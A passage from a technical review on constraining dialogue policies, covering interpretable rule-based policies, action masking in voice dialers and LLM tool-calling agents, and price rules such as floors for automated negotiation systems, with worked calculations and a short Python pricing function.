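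Another option is to drop the parser. *AgreeMate* (2024) adapts He and colleagues' design so that a language model reads the conversation directly, chooses the strategy and writes the reply. This prevents a parser from giving the policy the wrong act, but it also removes the explicit record of the buyer's bid, which a rule about concessions would need. For rules about money, a developer can keep that record by having a language model label the intent and ordinary code check that the price appears in the buyer's message.

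### Actions without labels

Some systems learn their own intermediate actions during training, without anyone defining what each action means. For example, the network might choose one of 50 numbered codes before writing each reply, and training adjusts the codes until they help predict the replies in the data. Researchers call such a code a latent variable.

An operator could write a rule that blocks latent code 17, but would first have to find out what the code does. It might produce mostly counteroffers and a few acceptances. It has no price argument, and the same behaviour might appear under code 4 after retraining. He et al. accept that latent variables can help researchers discover dialogue acts and make replies more varied, but argue that these variables provide no control over strategy.

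A developer can name the codes after training by reading samples of the replies each code produces. These names are guesses and, like a parser's labels, are sometimes wrong. Training also doesn't make the network use each code consistently with its name.

### Making the whole policy readable

A readable action shows what the policy chose but not why. If the policy itself is readable, the developer can edit it instead of adding an override.

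Ren, Xu and Yan (2016), in *Optimizing Human-Interpretable Dialog Management Policy Using Genetic Algorithm*, wrote a restaurant system's policy as six ordered clauses. At each turn the system uses the first one that applies:

1. At the start, welcome the caller.
2. If there is no valid interpretation of the caller's words, or the best one scores below θ₀, ask the caller to repeat.
3. If the caller has just rejected a detail, ask for that detail again.
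4. If a detail scores below θ₁, ask the caller to confirm it if the score is above θ₂, and otherwise ask for it.
5. If the system has not yet asked for further requirements, ask.
6. Otherwise, search the database with the details that score above θ₃.

People wrote the clauses, and a genetic algorithm set the four thresholds. It began with random sets of thresholds, tested each in simulated calls, and made new sets by combining and slightly changing the better ones. After 30 rounds, the policy earned more reward than the same clauses with hand-set thresholds. It also outperformed a policy trained by reinforcement learning, though that policy used a simple linear model and would be a weak baseline today.

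Ren and colleagues then removed clauses one at a time and retrained. To their surprise, the system did better without clause 5, especially when speech recognition was poor. They could test this easily because each behaviour had its own line. An operator can also add a clause at the top, where it takes precedence over the clauses below it.

A nine-clause version also did well on recorded calls. Its estimated reward was 129, against 122 for a policy based on reinforcement learning and 114 for one that imitated the original system. No caller used the nine-clause policy.

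Zhou, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Resource Constrained Dialog Policy Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, had a program learn the clauses as well. Their system, DILOG, generates candidate logic rules from hand-made patterns, gives each a weight and adjusts the weights to fit example dialogues. From one restaurant dialogue it learned this rule, among others:

`sys_request(V0) ← member_usr(V0), unknown(V0)`

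In English, the rule is that the system asks the user for V0 if V0 is a detail the user should supply and the system does not have it. The rule is not specific to restaurants. On simulated dialogues about restaurants, films, buses and weather, DILOG scored above 99 per cent for both the type of action and its arguments.

Readable rules let developers trace an error to a particular rule, whereas a neural network has no such rules to inspect. In one of the system's rare errors, a user asked for French food, received a recommendation and then asked for Chinese food. The system should have searched again, but it did nothing. Zhou and colleagues traced the failure to a rule that allows a search only when the requested item is unknown. The system already had a restaurant on record, which probably made the item count as known.

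DILOG did less well on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations between people. After a correction to its reply templates, it offered a suitable result in 91.4 per cent of dialogues and gave all the requested information in 90.2 per cent. Unnecessary actions do not lower either score. On restaurant dialogues, its F1 for matching the human clerk's actions was only 27.6 per cent, though other actions were sometimes good too. DILOG also cannot use confidence scores automatically, so it is poorly suited to noisy speech.

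Both systems handled tasks that mostly involve collecting details and searching a database. Bargaining and open-ended chat depend on more of the conversation than a short list of clauses can cover, so a learned policy with readable actions is more practical for those tasks.

### A checklist for an action set

- List the rules first, and write down the fact that each one tests. Each fact should have a place in an action or in the dialogue state.
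- Look for two replies that would have the same action although the operator would allow only one of them. Each such pair points to a missing argument.
- Have two people label the same 50 turns separately. If they often disagree, rewrite the definitions before training a parser.
- Count how often each action occurs in the training data. Merge rare actions unless a rule depends on the difference.
- Check that rules use the values the user will see, after any rounding or conversion.
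- Include `unknown`, and decide what each rule does when it appears.
- Measure the parser separately on the acts that trigger rules, because a good overall score can hide failures on rare ones.
- Give a log of actions to someone who did not design them, and ask what happened in the conversation. Compare the answer with the transcript.

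## Removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses

A mask removes forbidden actions from the policy's options, and the policy chooses among the rest. Masking suits rules that depend on facts the system already has, such as whether it has asked a caller to confirm a name.

### The arithmetic of a mask

Many policies give every action a probability, π(a | s), in the current state s. The rule adds a number m(a, s), which is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The system multiplies each probability by its number and divides the results by their new total:

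π′(a | s) = m(a, s) π(a | s) / Σ_b m(b, s) π(b | s)

Suppose a telephone dialer has recognised a name, and a rule forbids it to transfer the call before it has asked for confirmation.

| Action | Policy's probability | Mask | Product | Divided by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirm | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ask again | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The mask removes transferring but leaves confirming one and a half times as likely as asking again. If the system always takes the most probable action, it will now confirm instead of transferring. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, it will ask again on 40 per cent of such turns.

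The masked probabilities do not show how likely the policy was to choose the forbidden action. If the policy gives transfer 0.98, confirm 0.012 and ask again 0.008, masking transfer gives confirm 0.6 and ask again 0.4, as before. A developer should therefore log the original probabilities too. A policy that almost always gives transfer a probability near 1 may also have learned little about which of the other two actions is better.

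Other policies estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action, meaning the total reward they expect if they take it. For these, hand-written code lists the permitted actions A(s), which Williams calls nominating them, and the policy takes the one with the highest value:

a* = argmax Q(s, a), over the actions a in A(s)

Suppose transferring has an estimated value of 15, confirming 14 and asking again 12. If a rule forbids transferring, the dialer confirms, because confirming has the highest value of the remaining actions. Removing an action doesn't change the other values, so they don't need to be renormalized.

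### When every action is forbidden

Rules that are reasonable individually can together leave the policy with no allowed action. One rule might remove `transfer` until the caller has confirmed a name, another `confirm` after two failed confirmations, and a third `ask_again` after three attempts. If all three apply at once, the formula divides zero by zero, and the value-based version looks for the best item in an empty list. Either fault is likely to produce an error that someone will notice.

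A common way of programming the mask hides the fault. A neural network usually produces a raw score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes masks that replace each forbidden action's score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, so the action has almost no chance of being chosen. But if all three actions get that number, softmax gives each a probability of one third because their scores are equal. The dialer may then make a forbidden transfer, and the log will record it as an ordinary choice.

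The safest design includes one action that no rule can remove, such as transferring the caller to a person. The program should also count the permitted actions before it runs the policy.

### The AT&T voice dialer

Williams ran an early test of the value-based form in a 2008 dialer that let callers at AT&T's research lab ask for any of 50,000 employees by name. A hand-written version was already taking daily calls. Williams kept its controller but changed it to list every action it would accept at each turn instead of just one. Once the system had recognised a name, it could ask for the name again or confirm it. If several employees shared the name, it could also ask for a city and state, and if the employee had both an office phone and a mobile, it could ask which one to ring.

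The learned policy chose from this list using five inputs. Two were the probabilities that it had the right person and the right type of phone. The others were how many types of phone the person had, whether the name was ambiguous, and whether the system had already asked for confirmation. As described earlier, the reward subtracted 1 point for each system action and added or subtracted 20 points for the transfer.

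Williams trained the policy on sets of 10 to 10,000 simulated dialogues, in which the program picked at random among the permitted actions. He trained a second policy the same way but without the restrictions, so it could transfer a call to someone the caller had not confirmed, or ask for the city of a person whose name was unique. He repeated the training ten times for each set size and tested each policy on 1,000 more simulated dialogues.

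The masked policy needed far fewer dialogues than the unrestricted one to reach about the same success rate, and its rewards varied less between runs. With enough training, both policies did better than the hand-written controller.

Williams (2008), in *Demonstration of a POMDP Voice Dialer*, reports a success rate of 97 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the hand-written version. The rules still left much to the policy. The dialer learned to confirm a name at different levels of confidence depending on whether the person had a listed number. In one call the recogniser returned "Junlan Feng" twice, each time with low confidence, and the dialer combined the two results, confirmed the name and dialled.

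All these success rates come from simulation. The simulated callers followed models built from 320 real calls, and Williams used the same simulator for training and testing, so he never tested the policies on callers who behaved differently from those in training. He installed one of the trained policies in the lab's phone system, but was still collecting data from real callers when he published.

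He also warned that the policy might misestimate future rewards. The controller used its full record of the call to list the permitted actions, while the policy received only the five facts. Suppose the controller stops permitting `ask_again` after three attempts. Two calls may then look identical to the policy even though `ask_again` is permitted only in the first. The policy has a single estimate for both, which is likely to be too low for the first call and too high for the second. Giving the policy the number of attempts, or the list of permitted actions, would let it distinguish the two calls.

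### The price of always confirming

A call with an unnecessary question still counts as a success, so success rates do not reflect the drawback of the confirmation rule. The earlier comparison between confirming and transferring at once can be used to estimate the reward lost to such questions. The figures are again an illustration based on Williams's rewards, not results he measured.

Let p be the probability that the dialer has the right person. A transfer costs 1 point like any other action, so it earns 19 points if the person is right and loses 21 if not. Transferring at once is worth

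19p − 21(1 − p) = 40p − 21

Confirming first costs 1 point. If the caller says yes, the dialer transfers the call for 19 points. If the caller says no, it starts again, which is worth V. Provided it always hears the answer correctly, confirming first is worth

19p + V(1 − p) − 1

Subtracting the first value from the second gives (1 − p)(21 + V) − 1, the gain from confirming. With V = 15, the results are as follows.

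| Probability that the person is right | Transfer at once | Confirm first | Gain from confirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.98 | 18.2 | 17.92 | −0.28 |

The break-even point is 35/36, or about 97.2 per cent. Above it the rule loses points, though never more than the 1 point that the question costs. (The earlier threshold of 97.4 per cent assumed that starting again was worth 17.)

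The gain of 6.2 overstates what the rule adds to a learned policy. A policy with the exact value of p would confirm at 0.80 anyway, so the rule would change nothing there and would lose 0.28 points at 0.98. The rule helps when the policy is overconfident. Suppose some of the calls that the dialer rates at 0.98 really have a probability of 0.80. An unrestricted policy would transfer every call rated 0.98 at once. The rule breaks even if about 4.3 per cent of those calls, or one in 23, are really at 0.80.

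If the dialer confuses yes and no 5 per cent of the time, the rule's gain at 0.80 falls to about 5.7 points and its loss at 0.98 grows to about 0.5. An operator who worries mostly about wrong transfers would still use the rule.

### Training with the mask or adding it later

Williams applied his rules while the policy was learning. A developer can also add the mask after training, which is often the only option when another company trained the policy. The policy may then choose actions that are useful only when followed by ones the mask removes.

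Suppose, for example, that the dialer has the right person with probability 0.88, and asking for the name again would raise that to 0.99. For a policy trained without the rule, asking again and then transferring at once is worth 17.6 points, slightly more than the 17.52 for confirming now, so it asks again. The mask then forces it to confirm before transferring, which reduces the value of the whole sequence to 16.96. A policy trained with the rule would have learned to confirm right away.

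Removing a mask after training causes a different problem. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions that start with equal scores. When the policy takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, ordinary training changes the four scores by +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is masked, the changes are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked action's score does not change, so the policy learns nothing about whether to avoid that action in that situation.

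Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a small strategy game where a program gathers resources, using maps of four sizes. Policies trained with a mask scored 40 on every map when tested with it. When tested without it, they scored 33.5, 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4, from the smallest map to the largest. Removing a mask could do more harm in a dialogue, where a forbidden transfer would go through, than in this game, where an invalid move only wastes time.

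The same experiment compared masks with penalties. A penalty of 0.01 for each invalid move worked as well as the mask on the smallest map, but on the three larger maps no penalty produced an average score above 1. As the section on preconditions showed, a small penalty is enough to make the dialer's best policy confirm every time, but a program that mostly draws forbidden actions may never find that policy.

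*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives one reason unmasked training goes wrong. A network uses many of the same internal features in different states, so when training lowers the probability of an action where it is invalid, it can also lower it in states the program has not yet visited, where the action is valid. A dialer that learned to avoid transfers before confirmation might also become less likely to make them afterwards.

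Programmers can also apply a mask inconsistently, using it when drawing actions but ignoring it when updating the network. Huang and Ontañón tried this, and the policy scored well on most maps but changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map it needed 49 per cent of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18 per cent with a correctly applied mask.

A developer can list the permitted actions in a language model's prompt during training. *VAM* (2026) does this for chess. The prompt describes the position and lists the allowed moves, and ordinary code checks the model's answer. A move outside the list ends the episode with a penalty. The penalty discourages forbidden moves, but the model can still write one, so a system that needs a guarantee would have to keep checking the model's answers after training.

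### Hybrid Code Networks

By 2017 neural networks could learn a dialogue policy directly from transcripts, and Hybrid Code Networks added a mask to such a policy. Williams and colleagues divided each turn between the developer's code and the network:

1. Code finds names and other details in the user's message and updates a record of them. It can return a mask, as a string of ones and zeros, and facts that may help the network choose.
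2. The network receives these along with the user's words and the system's previous action. It keeps its own memory of the conversation and gives each action template a probability.
3. The program multiplies the probabilities by the mask and divides by the new total. It takes the most probable template, or draws one at random during reinforcement learning.
4. Code fills the gaps in the template, then sends the text to the user or runs an operation such as a database search. The result of the operation can inform the next turn.

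In Williams and colleagues' example, a user asks for the week's weather in Seattle. After step 3, the probabilities are 0.93 for the call `Forecast()`, 0.07 for "Anything else?", and 0.00 for a template for asking the user to confirm the city.

For two sets of restaurant dialogues, all the hand-written code, including the mask, came to about 250 lines of Python. The mask consisted of simple if-then rules. The system could search the database only when it had the details it needed, could offer a restaurant only after receiving results, and could not ask for a detail it already had.

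The first set, Task5, consisted of synthetic dialogues produced by rules. Every version of the network got every turn right when trained on all the data. With less data, the network needed far fewer dialogues to reach a given accuracy if it used the mask.

The second set, Task6, came from conversations between paid volunteers and several spoken dialogue systems. Williams and colleagues tested the network on it with and without the mask, and with and without embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the user's words.

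| Version | Correct turns | Entirely correct dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 54.0% | 1.2% |
| With embeddings | 55.6% | 1.3% |
| With mask | 53.1% | 1.9% |
| With embeddings and mask | 52.7% | 1.5% |

Adding the mask to the version with embeddings lowered turn accuracy from 55.6 to 52.7 per cent and raised the share of entirely correct dialogues from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent. The gain is only two dialogues in a thousand, which is weak evidence for the mask, while the loss of 29 correct turns in a thousand is harder to dismiss.

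The scoring may explain some of it. A turn counted as correct only if the network's reply exactly matched the recorded one, and the recorded systems did not always follow the rules that Williams and colleagues considered common sense. In one dialogue, the system tells a user, without searching the database, that no restaurant serves canapés. Williams and colleagues handled such cases with a table of searches known to find nothing, but wherever the mask forbade something a recorded system had done, the network was marked wrong even if its action was better. The training and test recordings also came from systems with different policies. Unless a person judges the disputed turns, we can't tell how many were wrongful overrides.

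Hybrid Code Networks applied the mask during training as well as in use, so a recorded action that the mask forbade had a probability of zero. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct action's probability, which is infinite when that probability is zero. Software often caps the loss to avoid a crash, and the network then learns nothing from the example. Developers can find these conflicts before training by running the mask over the transcripts and listing every turn where the mask forbids the recorded action, each of which is a mistake in either the rules or the data.

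The code also feeds the mask to the network as an input, so the network can distinguish two situations with different permitted actions, which Williams's dialer could not always do. In the name-dialling simulation described earlier, removing the mask slowed reinforcement learning, which agrees with the 2008 result.

### Masks for language-model agents

The dialer and the Hybrid Code Networks chose from short lists of actions. A language model writes a tool call one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a mask has to act on tokens. This is simple if each tool's name starts with a different token, but several names often share their first token.

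When a mask works token by token, tool names that start the same way can change the probabilities of the allowed actions. Suppose the dialer's three actions are now tools called `call_transfer`, `call_confirm` and `ask_again`, with the same probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model writes `call_` first with probability 0.8, and the mask has to permit this because `call_confirm` is allowed. The mask then removes `transfer`, leaving only `confirm`. The agent now confirms with probability 0.8 and asks again with probability 0.2, whereas a mask on whole actions would have given 0.6 and 0.4. Renaming the tools therefore changes how often the agent confirms, even though the rule and the model stay the same.

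Some products deliberately give related tools names with the same prefix. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how the agent Manus masks tokens according to its current state. All its browser tools start with `browser_` and its command-line tools with `shell_`, so one restriction on the prefix can limit the agent to one group. When a user sends a new message, Manus has to reply before it uses any tool.

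Ji advises against deleting a forbidden tool's description from the prompt instead of masking the tool. The model may get confused when earlier steps mention a tool that the prompt no longer describes. Changing the start of the prompt also prevents the provider from reusing its earlier processing of the text. With Claude Sonnet, newly processed text cost ten times as much as reused text. Ji gives no figures for how often the agent picks a wrong tool with or without the mask.

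A developer who uses a commercial model often cannot mask its tokens, because providers do not reveal the probability of every possible next token. The developer's code can instead ask the model for a whole call, discard it if a rule forbids it, and ask for another. If each proposal is an independent draw from the same probabilities, this gives exactly the same distribution as masking whole actions. However, it can be slow. The model needs two draws on average when the forbidden action has a probability of 0.5, and 50 draws when the probability is 0.98.

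*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C that uses both methods. For models whose probabilities are available, Agent-C checks a call while the model is still generating it and can go back to change one argument. For commercial models, it discards whole calls. In both cases, it makes a rejected proposal less likely on the next attempt and stops at a retry limit.

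Agent-C was tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One of the shop's rules forbids the agent to open an order until it has looked up the customer's ID and checked that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the system enforces the same rules that the test measures.

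The share of tasks that the agent finished while obeying the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. These gains are much smaller than the gains in compliance. The agent often failed to finish a task after a forbidden call was blocked, either because it found no other way to do it or for another reason.

A mask also gives an agent no guidance on what to do next. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that guidance. A language model first translates a company's manual into formal rules, and code then computes which tools are forbidden at each step and which would bring the task closer to completion. In a travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything. At the start, MENTOR masks the booking tools and the command that ends the task, and raises the probability of the distance check.

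MENTOR adds 0.5 to the probability of a helpful token, then more at each step where the agent ignores that token. If a forbidden tool has a probability of 0.7, a helpful one 0.1 and another permitted one 0.2, a plain mask would raise the helpful tool's probability to one third, while MENTOR's first increase brings it to three quarters. MENTOR therefore does much more than a mask, because its increase largely outweighs the policy's own preference among the permitted tools.

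Anand and colleagues compared this version with one that leaves the probabilities unchanged, rejects forbidden calls and sends the agent a message stating the rule the call broke and what to call instead. The table shows the percentage of 51 banking tasks and 39 healthcare tasks that each agent completed correctly in all five attempts.

| Model | Banking: no rules | Banking: mask and increase | Banking: refusal with advice | Healthcare: no rules | Healthcare: mask and increase | Healthcare: refusal with advice |
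|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 43 | 76 | 0 | 59 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37 | 63 | 80 | 23 | 79 | 92 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 | 84 | 90 | 87 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 | 67 | 80 | 15 | 74 | 82 |

The mask helped every model in both domains, but refusal with advice always scored higher. The gap was small for Qwen3.6, which did well without any rules, and the differences of a few points are within the margin of error. The larger gaps may arise because changing the probabilities pushes a model into calls it did not plan. Anand and colleagues warn that a mask poorly matched to a model's tool-call format can produce unexpected text. On a different set of tasks, written advice sometimes failed to help Llama, the weakest model, while the mask raised its scores from roughly 5–20 per cent to 30–60 per cent.

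MENTOR also had to let the agent stop when it could not finish. On that second set of tasks, MENTOR stopped blocking the command to end the task once the agent had made 25 tool calls, even if the agent still had duties to complete. Anand and colleagues do not recommend the system for conversations with people, because it controls only tool calls and the agent could still write anything to a user.

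## Replacing the chosen action or its details

A replacement rule can keep the kind of action the policy chose and set its details, or it can replace the whole action. Negotiation systems use both forms. For example, a system can learn from transcripts when to make a counteroffer and use a formula to set the price.

A rule can enforce the television owner's $230 minimum by raising the price in `counter(225)` to 230. But if the buyer has bid $225 and the policy chooses `agree`, the action has no price to raise, so a second rule has to replace the whole action with `counter(230)`. With only the first rule, the system may still sell the television for $225.

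After either change, the program must record the action it sent and discard the one the policy chose. Otherwise, the policy will choose its next action as if the program had already agreed to $225. This is easy to do in the neural model that He and colleagues trained on their Craigslist dialogues, because the model generates each act as a short sequence, with the intent before its arguments. The program can let the model generate `counter`, then supply the price and feed it back into the model's memory of the conversation.

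### A learned intent with a calculated price

He and colleagues also built a hybrid policy that learns the intent and calculates the price. When it plays the seller of the television, a turn goes as follows.

1. The parser labels the buyer's message as `propose(150)`.
2. A trigram model picks the next intent. It estimates, from the training dialogues, how often each intent follows the previous two. Suppose it picks `counter`.
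3. Code sets the price halfway between the two sides' current proposals. If the listing price counts as the seller's first proposal, the result is (275 + 150) / 2 = $212.50.
4. The generator turns `counter(212.50)` into a sentence.

A separate rule handles formal offers, which either side can make at any time. The agent rejects any offer worse than its limit and accepts all others. The seller's limit is 70 per cent of the listing price, or $192.50 for the television, and the buyer's limit is the full listing price, $275. If the hybrid uses these loose limits as stated, its buyer will accept a formal offer of $275 despite having a target of $192, and its seller will take $192.50 from someone who might have paid much more.

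Backus (2018) examined more than 25 million eBay listings with back-and-forth bargaining and found that buyers and sellers often made offers halfway between their positions. Splitting the difference is not always good for the seller. The person who sold the television answered the bid of $150 by asking $245, and the buyer then offered $225. Under the rule, the seller would have asked only $212.50, less than that buyer was willing to pay.

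The hybrid policy also plays a game called DealOrNoDeal, in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each item has a private value for each player, so the agent keeps an estimate of what the items are worth to its partner. When the two disagree, one rule gives up the item with the lowest value of

own value − partner's estimated value

and takes an item that the agent thinks is worth nothing to the partner. Suppose a hat is worth 5 to the agent and 1 to the partner, a book 2 and 4, and a ball 1 and 0. The differences are 4, −2 and 1, so the agent gives up the book and asks for the ball.

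Another rule makes the system accept any proposal that is better than the last one or better than a preset target. A partner could exploit the first condition by opening with a terrible proposal and then making a slightly better one.

### What happened when people played against it

He et al. put their systems online and paid people to negotiate. Each person was paired with either a randomly chosen system or another person, and afterwards rated from 1 to 5 how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human. The table gives the results for Craigslist bargaining. The policy in the fourth row also chooses acts, but it was trained with reinforcement learning to get the best price.

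| Partner | Human-likeness | Utility | Fairness | Agreement rate | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.91 | 10.2 |
| Learned acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.84 | 14.0 |
| Learned intents with rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | −0.46 | 0.75 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on utility | 2.8 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.22 | 6.7 |

The hybrid got better prices than learned acts alone but reached fewer agreements. It also scored 0.3 higher on human-likeness, a modest gain. A gap of the same size, between the learned acts and a model that chose words directly, was not statistically significant.

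Utility measures how good the final price was for the system. It is 0 at the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target, and 1 at the system's own target, which for a seller is the listing price. For the television, the midpoint is $233.50 and one unit of utility is $41.50, so a seller's utility at price P is

u = (P − 233.50) / 41.50

The buyer's utility is −u. A utility of 0.06 corresponds to a sale at about $236, and 0.23 to one at about $243.

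Fairness is the negative of the gap between the two sides' utilities, so 0 is the best score. Those utilities are u and −u, which makes fairness −2|u|. Every row of the published results fits this formula exactly, including the six systems that the table above leaves out. Once a system's utility is above zero, any further gain in utility lowers its fairness. The fall in fairness from −0.12 to −0.46 follows from the rise in utility from 0.06 to 0.23, so it should not count as a second effect of the rules.

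The exact fit also suggests that He and colleagues calculated fairness from the average utility instead of averaging the gap in each deal. Two deals with utilities of 1 and −1 would average 0 and look perfectly fair, even though each was as lopsided as the deals made by the reinforcement learning policy. The figures therefore show only which side a system favours on average, not how even its individual deals were.

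### What a failed negotiation costs

Whether the rules helped the system as a bargainer depends on how bad it is to end without a deal. The utility column must leave out failed negotiations, because a policy that reaches agreement only 22 per cent of the time could hardly average 1.00 otherwise. If a failure costs c units, the average result of a conversation is

agreement rate × utility − (1 − agreement rate) × c

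With c set to 1, as in the training reward, the hybrid scores −0.08, learned acts alone −0.11, and reinforcement learning −0.56. The hybrid scores higher than learned acts alone unless c is above about 1.36. For the television, a c that high would mean the owner would rather sell it for less than $177 than keep it.

Reinforcement learning comes out ahead of the hybrid only if c is below about 0.09, which is small but not negligible. An owner who is indifferent between keeping the television and selling it for $230, for example, has a c of 0.08 and, on these averages, would do about equally well with either policy. The reinforcement learning policy closes far fewer sales, but at much higher prices. The averages cover both buyers and sellers and several kinds of goods, so they are only a rough guide to one sale. A marketplace that wants its customers to come back would also care about failed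 conversations.

In the item-division game, the hybrid looked better than learned acts alone on nearly every measure. Human-likeness rose from 3.2 to 4.2 and the agreement rate from 0.67 to 0.72. The system's own score stayed at 5.2 points, while its partner's rose from 5.0 to 5.2. Because the players value the items differently, a swap can help one without hurting the other, which isn't possible when they have only a price to settle. The rule for giving up items looks for swaps of this kind.

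### Why the stubborn policy failed with people

He et al. used reinforcement learning to train the bargaining policy for 5,000 conversations against a fixed model that had learned to imitate the human dialogues. This simulated partner often gave in after a few turns of insistence, so the policy learned to name a price and refuse to change it. People became annoyed when it would not compromise, and most of those conversations ended without a deal.

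One of the published chats shows the same behaviour in a different bot, which had trained to prolong conversations. The bot wanted to buy a Fitbit activity tracker listed at $60. It suggested $36 three times. The seller then refused to go below $50, and the bot entered a formal offer of $36, which the seller rejected. If the bot had split the difference after its first bid, it would have suggested $48, and then $49 once the seller came down to $50. Another bot, using only learned acts, bought the same tracker for $49.

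He et al. attribute the hybrid's better results to the knowledge that a small compromise works better than sticking to one price. This is plausible, although the first concession on the television would be $62.50, which is not small. But they did not add the compromise rule to the policy that had learned to be stubborn. The hybrid was never trained with reinforcement learning, so the rule had no learned stubbornness to correct.

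The comparison with learned acts alone has a similar problem. That system chose both intent and price with a neural network that used the whole dialogue. The hybrid added the pricing and acceptance rules, but it also replaced the network with the trigram model, which uses only the last two intents. The better prices might come from the rules and the lost agreements from the weaker model, or the trigram model might have helped by ending conversations sooner. Separating these effects would require testing the same intent model with and without the rules.

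### The missing floor

Splitting the difference goes wrong when the other side does not move. Suppose the seller starts at $275 and the buyer stays at $150. The seller asks $212.50, then (212.50 + 150) / 2 = $181.25, which is already below its limit of $192.50. After n counteroffers, the price is

150 + 125 / 2ⁿ

which gets closer and closer to whatever the buyer first said.

The rule for formal offers doesn't stop the seller from proposing $181.25 in the chat. If the buyer accepts and enters that price as a formal offer, the seller rejects it because it is below $192.50.

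The rule also rewards a buyer for refusing to compromise. If the buyer stays at $150 after the seller has asked $212.50, the seller comes down by another $31.25. If the buyer moves up to $200, the seller comes down by only $6.25.

He and colleagues describe using the limit to accept or reject offers, but they state no limit for counteroffers. Stanford NLP's project page, *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents*, links to their code. Anyone reusing the code should test it with a buyer who repeatedly offers $150 before letting it sell anything. The dialogues don't supply a floor either. In the sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains*, the field for each side's bottom line is empty. The 70 per cent limit is a convention, and a real owner would have to provide a figure.

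The missing rule is short. This version also limits how far the seller can come down in one turn, and prevents it from raising a price it has already offered:

```
def counter_price(last_ask, buyer_bid, floor, max_step):
    midpoint = (last_ask + buyer_bid) / 2
    price = max(midpoint, last_ask - max_step)
    price = min(price, last_ask)
    return max(price, floor)
```

The floor comes last so that it takes precedence over everything else. The table shows what the seller asks for when the buyer stays at $150.

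| Seller's turn | Split the difference | With a floor of $192.50 | With a floor of $230 and steps of at most $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $275.00 | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| 1 | $212.50 | $212.50 | $260.00 |
| 2 | $181.25 | $192.50 | $245.00 |
| 3 | $165.63 | $192.50 | $230.00 |
| 4 | $157.81 | $192.50 | $230.00 |

A floor also limits the damage from a misread bid. If the parser reads the 10 in "10-year-old TV" as an offer, the midpoint is $142.50, but the seller in the last column still asks $260. When the buyer has not named a price, there is no midpoint to compute, so the system should ask for a bid or repeat its own price.

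Once the seller reaches the floor, it can only repeat its price, as the stubborn policy did. When the calculated price equals the last one, a second rule should replace `counter` with `insist`, the action that repeats the previous price. Otherwise the generator may choose a sentence that announces a new price and then give the old one.

The same floor has to apply to `agree` and to formal offers. Storing the figure in one place keeps the three rules consistent when the owner changes it.

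### Whether current models still need a price rule

Language models negotiate far more fluently than the systems of 2018, but some still agree to bad prices. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested models as sellers that could approach several buyers. Llama-3.3-70B sold below its own cost in 35.9 per cent of negotiations, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so in 14.8 per cent. After reinforcement learning with rewards that code could verify, the Qwen3 model never sold below cost. Its deal rate rose from 35.5 to 82.8 per cent, and its share of the available profit rose from about 5 to 70 per cent.

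A price floor would have stopped the below-cost sales without any training, but it could not have found the better buyers or closed the extra deals, as training did. Training still does not guarantee that the model will never sell below cost. The standard errors imply about 250 negotiations per model, and 250 negotiations without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. The floor takes one line of code, so a seller has little reason to leave it out after training.

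*AgreeMate* let a model choose both the action and the price, with no rule to check them. Its prompt gave the negotiators general aims, such as accepting reasonable offers close to their targets. In one experiment, small Llama models took on personalities and bargained over 30 Craigslist listings. The paper's fairness score is 1 at the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's targets and 0 at either target, so a negative score means a price beyond one of them. An aggressive buyer and a fair seller scored −0.35. If the television's price missed by that average amount in the buyer's favour, it would be about $15 below the buyer's own target.

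A model can also take too long to reach an acceptable price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared models bargaining over supply contracts with a calculated benchmark, in which each side makes its best move given what it believes about the other. The models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. Once the study penalised delay, the models kept only 66.2 per cent of the gain, while the benchmark kept 96.4 per cent. A price floor would not reduce this loss. A rule that calculated better opening offers might, but it would need estimates of the other side's costs and patience, which simple rules such as splitting the difference do not use.

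### Language models with prices set by code

Some recent systems divide the work as the hybrid policy does, using a language model for everything except the price. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024) found that models did worse as buyers than as sellers, and that larger models were not much better buyers. In its proposed method, OG-Narrator, code generates the buyer's offers and a language model puts them into words. This raised the buyer's deal rate from 26.67 to 88.88 per cent and increased profits about tenfold. The gain is much larger than the Craigslist hybrid's, but the unaided buyers started from a far lower deal rate. The models tested are also more than two years old, so the code might help a current model less.

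Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FishBargain*, describe a system for people selling second-hand goods on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. It closely resembles the hybrid policy:

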